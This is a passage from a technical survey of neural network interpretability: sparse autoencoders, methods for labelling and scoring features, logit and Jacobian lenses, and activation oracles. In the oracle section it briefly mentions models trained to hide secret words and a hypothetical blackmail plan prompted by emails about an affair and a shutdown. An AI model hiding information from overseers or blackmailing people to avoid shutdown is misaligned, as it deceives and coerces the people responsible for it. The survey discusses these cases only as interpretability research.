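Another option is to make the image-text model itself sparse. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) made CLIP's final layer 72 times wider, at 55,296 dimensions, and added a ReLU. They then trained the model on CLIP's usual task of matching images with captions, without a reconstruction loss or a sparsity penalty. On average, only 0.66% of the trained model's dimensions (about 365) were active.

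The sparse model averaged 75.6% accuracy on six image classification tests, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP. It did slightly worse on ImageNet (77.1% against 78.0%) and at finding the right image for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the wider layer increases the number of parameters in the image encoder by 14%, which may account for some of the gains.

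Most of the sparse model's features responded to both images and text, unlike those that Papadimitriou and colleagues found. The training task makes this likely, because the model has to match images with captions, and when no value is negative, their vectors can have a similarity above zero only if they share an active feature. The result shows that CLIP can learn shared features, but not that ordinary CLIP has shared features that SAEs miss.

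Qin and colleagues then connected the sparse encoder to a language model and changed individual features. Setting the "dog" feature to zero and raising the "cat" feature made the model describe a dog as a cat. In a larger test on 50,000 photographs, this steering worked best with one or two features. Strong changes to many features often produced abnormally long answers.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

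In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested whether methods could detect a given concept in a text and steer a model towards it, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the detection test, difference-of-means vectors had an average AUROC of about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for SAE features. Wu and colleagues had picked the SAE features by their automatically written labels. When they used labelled examples instead, the score rose to about 0.92. In the steering test, prompting the model scored about 0.89 out of 2, and SAE features scored about 0.17.

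Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests missing from the training data. Linear probes on the ordinary activations were almost perfect. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted it well but did clearly worse on the new kinds of requests. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

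A broader study suggests that the result for harmful intent was not specific to that concept. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes when training data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data. One might expect a dictionary of meaningful features to help in these conditions. Shi and colleagues report that the SAE probes did worse on average in all four, though they did better on some individual datasets.

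Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests measure the wrong use. In each test, the researchers knew the concept in advance and could collect examples of it. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods for that situation, and describe SAEs as a tool for exploring what features exist. The distinction is fair, since nobody can collect examples of a concept they haven't thought of. But it doesn't support using SAEs for steering, and it doesn't show how many of a model's features an SAE discovers.

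Board games allow a partial check, because the state of the board is known exactly. A language model trained on chess moves must track the pieces to predict legal moves. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well single SAE features identified facts about the board in such a model. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a chess model with random weights. The SAEs had captured real information about the board without labels, but much of what the probes recovered had no single matching feature. Combinations of features did better, reconstructing the board with a score of 0.85.

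Artificial data allow a stricter test. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 features on them. When all the directions were active equally often, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the directions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. TopK SAEs found 99.9% of them and Matryoshka SAEs 0.03%. The test may be unfair to Matryoshka SAEs because the artificial features had no general and specific levels, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from almost entirely wrong features. Researchers have no list of true directions for a real model, so they have to judge each feature by the inputs that activate it and by what happens when they change the feature.

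## Labelling features and testing the labels

A sparse autoencoder numbers its features but does not name them. To find out what feature 2,208 stands for, someone has to look at the inputs that activate it, summarise them in a phrase and check whether the phrase fits other inputs. Neurons have to be labelled in the same way, and most labelling methods were first developed for them.

### Examples and synthetic images

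Labelling usually starts with a feature's *top-activating examples*, the ten or twenty images or passages on which its value is highest. If nearly all of them contain stripes, the label is "stripes". This method ignores weaker activations and can't reveal exceptions, such as the word "short" in the absorption example.

People also readily find patterns in examples. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on sentence vectors from BERT, an early transformer language model. Annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated a single coordinate of the vectors, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. They seldom saw patterns in random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real. But random directions produced them about as often as coordinates did, probably because sentences that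 project strongly onto the same direction tend to be similar. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the direction as a unit.

*Feature visualisation* creates an image instead of searching for one. It starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever way raises the feature's activation, usually with constraints that keep the picture from dissolving into static. The result can be misleading because it lies outside the range of normal images. Suppose a neuron computes

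ReLU(x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂ − 2),

where x₁ measures stripes and x₂ measures a fine dot pattern that never exceeds 2 in photographs. On photographs, the neuron detects only stripes. If the starting noise has x₂ = 3, however, adding dots raises the activation three times as fast as adding stripes, and the picture fills up with dots. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone can exploit this deliberately, by altering a network so that its visualisations show arbitrary pictures while its behaviour on natural images stays the same. Even without tampering, Borowski and colleagues found that natural images helped people predict a neuron's activations more than synthetic ones did.

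### Masks, word lists and descriptions

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the human judge with a set of images in which people have outlined objects, parts, textures and colours. For each unit k, it finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. The positions above the threshold in image x form the unit's mask Mₖ(x). If L_c(x) is the outlined region for concept c, the score is the *intersection over union*, summed over all images:

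IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

If the unit's masks cover 60 pixels, the concept covers 80 and they share 40, the union is 100 pixels and the score is 0.4. The unit takes the name of its best-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04. The low cutoff allows for the small size of the masks, which cover only 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept such as sky fills 10% of all pixels, a unit active only on sky can score at most 0.5/10 = 0.05. Scores for large and small concepts are therefore hard to compare. The method also can't give a unit a name that isn't in the annotated set.

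CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to score every image against every word in a list, then labels a neuron with the word whose scores best follow its activations, so it needs no outlines. Suppose a neuron has activations of 9, 1 and 8 on pictures of a zebra, a lake and a striped shirt. CLIP's scores for "zebra" might be 0.33, 0.17 and 0.19, and for "stripes" 0.30, 0.18 and 0.29. The "stripes" scores follow the activations more closely, so the label is "stripes". CLIP's mistakes carry over into the labels, as they do in concept bottlenecks.

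MILAN writes its own descriptions of neurons. It looks for the text d that maximises the *pointwise mutual information*, log p(d | E) − log p(d), where E is the set of image regions in which the neuron is active. The second term penalises phrases that would fit almost anything. If "an animal" has probability 0.2 given the regions and 0.1 in general, it scores ln 2 ≈ 0.7. If "striped legs" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001, it scores higher, at ln 50 ≈ 3.9, although it is the less probable description of the regions.

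### Predicting activations from a label

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a test that most later work on language models has adopted. One language model reads passages together with a neuron's activation on each token and writes an explanation. A second model, the simulator, receives only the explanation and new passages, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations aₜ and the predictions pₜ:

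r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √(Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)²),

where ā and p̄ are averages. For example, if the true activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 0 and the predictions are 0, 6, 2 and 0, then r = 32/√(48 · 24) ≈ 0.94. Halving all the predictions leaves r unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

Paulo and colleagues later proposed two tests that need less compute because a model only answers yes or no. In *detection*, the model judges whether a passage contains anything that fits the explanation. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on passages where the feature is active and its accuracy on passages where it isn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

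These scores measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active, but a label that does this well may not describe the feature's effect on the output. For example, a feature that is active on the word "not" might have no effect on how the model handles negation. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports a growing demand for causal evaluation.

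#### Good scores without the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a rule can predict a neuron's activations if it ignores the explanation. The answer depends on how the test passages were chosen, and simulation tests typically mix a neuron's top-activating passages with random ones. Suppose the activations are 4 and 0 in a top passage and 0 and 0 in a random one. Predicting 1 for both tokens of the first passage and 0 for both tokens of the second gives a correlation of 0.58, although it uses no information about what the neuron detects. OpenAI's files list the top passages first, so a rule can predict activity throughout the first five passages. On 400 neurons, this rule, which Chen chose after seeing the data, had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions.

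In fuzzing, the position of the marked tokens can reveal the right answer without the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores fuzzing results on passages cut to 17 tokens around the feature's peak. In 500 features of GPT-2 small, the peak was on the ninth token in 91% of the active passages. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. The site doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. If the marks in inactive passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not reliably better than the language models.

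The language models did use the explanations. In the few cases where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely made the same mistake. On passages cut at random places, a commercial model called Jev averaged a correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given explanations shuffled between features. This comparison shows that the explanations carried information. The first score alone would not show it, because 0.3 could be excellent or worthless depending on how well the best uninformed rule does on the same passages.

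A single score can also be very noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a feature in Pythia-160M that received five almost identical explanations, all about algebraic equations and assigning values to variables. Their simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, but all five had a detection score of 0.650.

### Features of random networks and random features

If feature labels reflect what a model has learned, they should score worse on an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* by training SAEs on transformers with random weights, much like the weight-randomisation tests for attribution maps. Across a range of Pythia sizes, the automated scores were often similar to those for trained models. The paper was later retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish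 Trained and Random Transformers*. One plausible reason for the result is that a random transformer's activations still carry information about which words are in the text, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to label. A test that depends on learned structure can do better. For example, the chess test in the previous section clearly separated a trained model from a random one.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model and randomised part of the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

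- The *frozen decoder* has random feature directions that never change, but its encoder learns when to activate them.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8.
- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights, which largely fix the inputs that activate each feature. The directions are learned.

The main tests used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each of 200 features, then used the label to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature. The probing test measured how well the single best feature predicted a property such as sentiment. In the editing test, the researchers replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still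 gives French as its language. The editing score averages how well the edit changed the intended fact and how well it preserved the others.

The headline results compare the baselines with trained SAEs at 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, as the full results for BatchTopK SAEs make clear:

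| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing task, because it fails completely at the first half and succeeds completely at the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better. Trained SAEs themselves scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in a later layer of Gemma and in a layer of Llama 3 8B, so the near-ties there are not very informative.

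The soft-frozen decoder is the most competitive baseline, but its directions are only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum similarity of 0.95 to the starting point, which lowers the possible 0.6 to 0.31. The probing score then fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. Small learned shifts may therefore account for much of the baseline's performance, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest something similar.

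A label describes the inputs that activate a feature, and the encoder determines those inputs. In both decoder baselines the encoder was free to learn, which makes their interpretability scores less surprising. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Still, the soft-frozen features got labels almost as good as those of ordinary features, so a high interpretability score can't establish that a feature's direction is correct. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs, and recommend reporting frozen baselines alongside any new design.

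#### Known features with unequal frequencies

The previous section described a test on artificial activations in which all 3,200 features were active equally often. In a second, more realistic version, some features are active on about 6% of inputs and others on only about three in a million, with an average of 20 active at a time, as before. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

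Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on active features allows fewer alternative solutions. They consider its advantage an artefact of the simple setup, since frozen versions of TopK were also competitive on Gemma. That doesn't follow, because a tie on the standard tests can't show that TopK failed to find the right features if those tests can't measure whether an SAE has found them.

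In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that earlier artificial tests are too unrealistic to settle much, which is the main objection to small tests of this kind. Their benchmark has correlated features arranged in hierarchies, and SAEs tested on it can also reconstruct their inputs well without learning good features. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it and measured the average similarity between each true feature and the closest learned one. With 20 active features, TopK scored 0.64 and the others 0.31 to 0.44. With 100, TopK scored 0.83 and the others 0.38 to 0.50. TopK's lead therefore holds on more structured data, and how many features an SAE recovers depends a good deal on how many it is allowed to use at once.

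The audit mentioned earlier, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, rejected two of SAEBench's measures and found the rest noisier than researchers had assumed. It did not reject the automated interpretability score or the editing test, but Shi and colleagues point out that it never checked these two against known features. It checked only whether they gave consistent results and separated one SAE from another, which a measure can do while measuring the wrong thing.

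### Testing labels on people

Automated scores are a proxy for human understanding, which researchers can also measure directly. In the forced-choice task used in earlier studies of vision models, participants saw images that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that participants could choose correctly by elimination. For example, if the weakly activating images often show corn, participants can infer that a new image of corn is probably the wrong answer without knowing what the neuron detects.

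As a control, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the neuron's activation range, which give almost no information about it. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. An earlier study had scored ResNet-50 as more interpretable, at 83% against 80%. Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines from these scores and concluded that the order reverses. That conclusion depends on subtraction being the right correction. As a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, the results are 23/40 and 26.4/46.4, or about 57% for both networks. The control does show that the raw scores aren't comparable.

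For their own study, they trained TopK SAEs on six vision transformers and chose features that mattered for classifying 559 ImageNet pictures. Two of the models were trained on labelled images, and the other four were *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic visualisation, nine top-activating images and RISE heatmaps of where the feature was active. The task included no wrong answers for them to eliminate.

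In the *localizability* task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and m the share whose value is no higher than the heatmap's average. The score is 0.5·p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5·(p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise. If m is 0.7, a click at p = 0.85 scores 0.75 and a click at p = 0.35 scores 0.25.

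In the *semanticity* task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. *Plausibility* is the average CLIP similarity between the description and small crops from the nine images. Descriptions of unrelated features average 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a sentence encoder. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table gives each model's results, with localizability out of 100.

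| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is the same size, on all three measures of understanding. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on localizability and agreement, so people may not understand a feature that seems clear to them. The test may have favoured the models trained on labels, because it used ImageNet pictures and features that help to identify ImageNet classes.

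#### Compact features and broad categories

The best predictor of a model's scores was *locality*, the degree to which its features concentrate on small regions. Colin and colleagues compute it from a heatmap x with n pixels as

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, H is 0 if all are equal, 0.59 if two are equal and two are zero, and 1 if only one is active. Across the six models, the rank correlation of locality with localizability was 0.91, and with plausibility 0.99. The localizability scale doesn't create this result. Random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5·m, and m is usually higher for compact features, so guessing scores lower on them. Compact features give people something definite to point at and describe, whereas a diffuse feature leaves them to guess what several regions have in common.

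Models also scored higher if they agreed with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset, this agreement correlated with localizability at 0.84 and with plausibility at 0.85. On a second dataset, the correlations were weaker and not significant. Agreement about fine differences, such as those between butterfly species, didn't predict the scores.

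These findings are suggestive at best because they come from only six models, and locality may just be correlated with some other property that matters. The small sample also weakens the paper's claim that interpretability and performance are unrelated. The correlation between plausibility and accuracy at dividing images into labelled regions was −0.77, which isn't significant for six models but is not good evidence that there is no trade-off. DINOv3 is the most encouraging case, because its training explicitly promotes local features and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

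### Measures that disagree

Human studies are slow, so Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the explain-and-predict test to images. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA caption every cell. A language model, Gemma, infers a feature's label from the captions and activations of five top-activating images. Gemma then uses the label and the captions of ten other images, five top-activating and five random, to predict the activation in every cell. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

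The average score was 0.35 with real captions and −0.01 with shuffled captions, so the score depends on the captions' content. In a small check against human judgement, sixteen people did the same task for two features, and their scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62 over 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). A low score can also result from the caption, which may leave out the texture that a feature detects.

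They applied this score and six standard measures to 27 combinations of SAE design, image encoder and dataset. Reconstruction was good in all 27, with at least 89% of the variance explained, but the automated score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. A TopK SAE that explained 95% of the variance had the lowest score. Among the standard measures, the share of active features, the similarity between directions, and the directions' distance from real activations all correlated strongly with one another. The conclusion that the measures correlate "neither with one another" nor with the automated score is therefore slightly too strong. Two of these three correlations were in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected.

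The automated score also failed to track the *monosemanticity score*, which is meant to measure whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Chiaburu and colleagues compute that score by multiplying the similarity of each pair of images by the feature's two activations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and averaging over all pairs in the dataset. A rare feature therefore scores close to zero even if the images that activate it are all alike. If it is fully active on 10 of 1,000 images and those ten are identical, only 90 of the 999,000 ordered pairs contribute, for a score of about 0.0001. Consistent with this, the SAE design with the fewest active features had the lowest monosemanticity scores throughout, although its automated scores were often the highest. At least part of the disagreement comes from how the monosemanticity score treats rarity, and that part is not evidence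 about how well people would understand the features.

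## Reading activations as words

A feature's label summarises what many inputs have in common. Researchers can also translate a single activation into words. The simplest way is to apply the output matrix that every language model already has to the activation, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score.

### The logit lens and two corrections

In 2020, a blogger called nostalgebraist applied the output matrix to activations from a model's middle layers, as if they came from the last one. This is the *logit lens*:

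softmax(W · norm(h)),

where h is the residual stream at some layer, W is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output. It works fairly well in late layers, because each layer only adds to the stream and a late stream already resembles the final one. Earlier layers can encode the same information along other directions. The output matrix doesn't match those directions, so the readout is often meaningless even when the information is there.

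The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces h with Ah + b. Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, object that this rewards guessing the answer early, when a researcher usually wants to see the steps before it. Their *Jacobian lens* replaces h with Jh, where J is an average of derivatives:

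J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t].

The derivative is a matrix that describes how a small change in the activation at position t changes the final residual stream at position t′. The average covers t and all later positions, across a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that J comes from the model's own derivatives, not from training on a decoding task.

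Averaging over texts shows what an activation generally makes the model likely to mention, because effects specific to one text shrink in the average. Suppose a small step along some direction raises the score of "France" by 0.5 in each of ten texts, and raises "Paris" by 2 only in the one text that asks for a capital. The averages are 0.5 for "France" and 0.2 for "Paris", so we read the direction as "France".

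We can compare the three lenses on a toy model whose residual stream has two numbers, ignoring the rescaling. To score tokens, the output matrix uses the vector (1, 0) for "Mars", (0, 1) for "red" and (−1, 0) for the meaningless fragment "vah". The model has to name the colour of a planet that the prompt describes but doesn't name. At a middle layer its activation is (−2, 1), and the later layers on average reverse the sign of the first number.

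| Lens | Activation after the map | Mars | red | vah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit: h | (−2, 1) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Tuned: h + (2, 3) | (0, 4) | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Jacobian: first number reversed | (2, 1) | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern on a real prompt in Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. With increasing depth, the top word under the Jacobian lens changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" in the lower 58% of the network. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards. In the first third of the network, none of the lenses produced anything meaningful. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the logit lens there, but almost entirely through b, which is the same for every input.

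They then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing where the next token was a full stop or a line break. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. These comparisons come from the inventors of the Jacobian lens, who also call the logit lens very useful in practice.

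All three lenses can show only single tokens. "Blackmail", for example, takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it shows up as "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a direction for each of 12,700 common words, using activations from just before the word appeared. Swapping the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". This *template lens* sometimes skips to the answer, a fault it shares with the tuned lens.

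### Having a language model describe the activation

A ranked list of words leaves out how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is counting a spider's legs or from one that is listing unrelated things. Several newer methods instead have a language model write a sentence about the activation.

*Patchscopes*, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, do this without any training. A researcher takes an activation from one run of a model and patches it into a second run, whose prompt is designed to draw out the activation's content. The second prompt might list names with short descriptions and end in a placeholder. With the activation patched in at the placeholder, the model then describes what the activation represents. For the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales", activations from the first layers made the model describe Wales the country,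 and activations from a few layers later made it describe Diana. The model apparently needs those layers to combine the words into a representation of one person.

LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), trains a language model to answer questions about a target model's activations. To make training data, they give the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, record its activations, and pair these with questions and answers about the instruction. *Activation oracles* extend the idea to a wider range of questions. Karvonen and colleagues used one to recover secret words from models trained to give clues about them, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Model Organism Lottery*. An oracle can also take the difference between two models' activations as its input.

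A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation without being given a question about it. One model writes the description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Gurnee and colleagues see a risk in training the two models together, because the second can learn to use details that the first invented.

### What the answering model adds

Suppose an activation represents the Eiffel Tower and nothing else. If an oracle is asked which city the text is about, it can answer "Paris" because it learned the tower's location in training. The correct answer therefore isn't evidence that the activation contained the city. Questions about motives can have the same problem. An oracle that detects an email about an affair and another about a shutdown could infer a blackmail plan that the target model never formed.

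The easiest control is to shuffle the activations between inputs and ask the oracle the same questions. If the oracle is right 80% of the time with the correct activations and 65% with shuffled ones, the question and the oracle's general knowledge account for most of its success. Another control gives a language model the original text without any activations. If that model does as well as the oracle, the oracle may have recovered the text from the activations and then reasoned about it, and anyone with the text could do that reasoning without the activations. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that such methods could do well on existing benchmarks without access to the target's activations, and that the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge.

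A stricter control uses information that the answering model can't have. Researchers can train the target model on an invented fact or a secret word, then ask the answering model about it using the target's activations on inputs that don't mention it. Apart from lucky guesses, a right answer must then come from the activation. As with probes, though, the target may not use the information. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as removing the direction for the supposed content and checking whether the target's behaviour changes as the description implies.

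The lenses add much less, since they only multiply by fixed matrices, which contain no information about Paris. A person then does most of the interpretation by picking out the meaningful words from the list.

### Words for images

CLIP places images and text in one space, so its image vectors can be put into words without a language model. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) split an image's similarity to a caption into contributions from the attention heads of CLIP's image encoder, just as a language model's logit can be split into contributions from the model's parts.

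One way to describe an attention head in CLIP is to search a large pool of short texts for the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's contributions across many images. Removing that direction and repeating the search produces a list of texts for the head. Some heads' lists were mostly colours, while others were mostly numbers or places. Removing heads associated with location made CLIP better at recognising birds on misleading backgrounds, which supports these descriptions. The method covers only what each head adds directly to the output, so it underestimates heads that work by changing the input of later heads.

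SpLiCE, by Bhalla and colleagues (2024), describes the whole image vector z with a short list of words. It looks for non-negative weights w that minimise

‖z − Cw‖² + λ(w₁ + w₂ + …),

where the columns of C are CLIP's vectors for about 10,000 common words. This is the loss of a sparse autoencoder, but with a dictionary of words in place of learned features. The list depends on the vocabulary. Take z = (0.8, 0.6), "dog" at (1, 0), "snow" at (0, 1) and λ = 0.2. The best weights are 0.7 for "dog" and 0.5 for "snow", with a loss of 0.26. If the vocabulary also has "husky" at (0.8, 0.6), that word alone, with a weight of 0.9, brings the loss down to 0.19, and both "dog" and "snow" drop off the list. A missing word doesn't mean that the image vector lacks the concept.

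In a vision-language model, the logit lens also works on the image tokens. For the photograph of the red bus, a researcher can apply the output matrix to the residual stream at each visual token and look for "bus" or "red" among the top words. Neo and colleagues (2024) found that visual tokens in LLaVA became easier to read this way in later layers, although nothing in training requires an image token to predict a word. They also found that removing the tokens covering an object cut the model's accuracy at identifying it by more than 70%. If the image comes before the question, these readouts can't depend on the question, because tokens draw only on earlier positions. The readouts can show what the model recognised in a patch, but researchers have to look at later positions to find out how it used this to answer.

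### A workspace of words

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to test whether some of a language model's activations play a role similar to that of the shared workspace in *global workspace theory*, an idea from neuroscience. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing happens in separate specialised systems, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can use. People can then report the information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues took no position on whether models have experiences.

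Their candidate is the *J-space*, the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few lens vectors (typically up to 25) with positive weights. A lens vector is the direction that the Jacobian lens associates with one token. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than about 10% of the variance.

The main intervention swaps two concepts. If the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap turns the activation (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). When the vectors overlap, the method solves for the amount of each in the activation, then exchanges the amounts. On a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, though the prompt named neither animal. Over 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54%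 in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The vector for the intermediate concept, "spider", might contain part of the vector for the answer, "8". An experiment tested this by comparing the effects of swapping each one. Swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

They also built vectors for the unspoken concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Each vector's J-space part carried only 10–15% of its variance. Swapping just this part gave the intended answer in 61% of 90 trials, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. When they swapped the rest while holding the concept's J-space part at its original value, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the effect of swapping the rest had passed through the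 J-space in later layers.

#### Tasks that bypass it

Part of this follows from how lens vectors are constructed. They are directions with a strong average effect on the model's words, so changing them should change what it reports, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Their tests of tasks that don't depend on the J-space are more informative. They gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

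This swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model could have continued in Spanish by drawing on the unchanged passage. A second experiment, on line-breaking, applied its swap everywhere. To break lines at the right place, a model has to track how many characters it has written. When the model was asked for a line's length, number words appeared in the readout, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it only had to continue the text, no number words appeared and the swap didn't move the line break. The swap had little to exchange there, so the absence of number words is stronger evidence than the unmoved line break that line-breaking uses a count stored elsewhere.

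Removing the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say, also affected some tasks more than others. The heaviest form of this removal left sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions almost unaffected but reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

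#### Objections

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The brain sustains its workspace through recurrent activity, which is largely absent in the language model. The theory also predicts dedicated neurons, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else in the layer. About 25 lens vectors are active at a time, far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory.

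Tests by Gurnee and colleagues on lists of unrelated words weakened the last objection. Only about six of the words already read were present at once, and only one or two in any single layer. Many of the 25 vectors are evidently near-synonyms or aspects of one idea.

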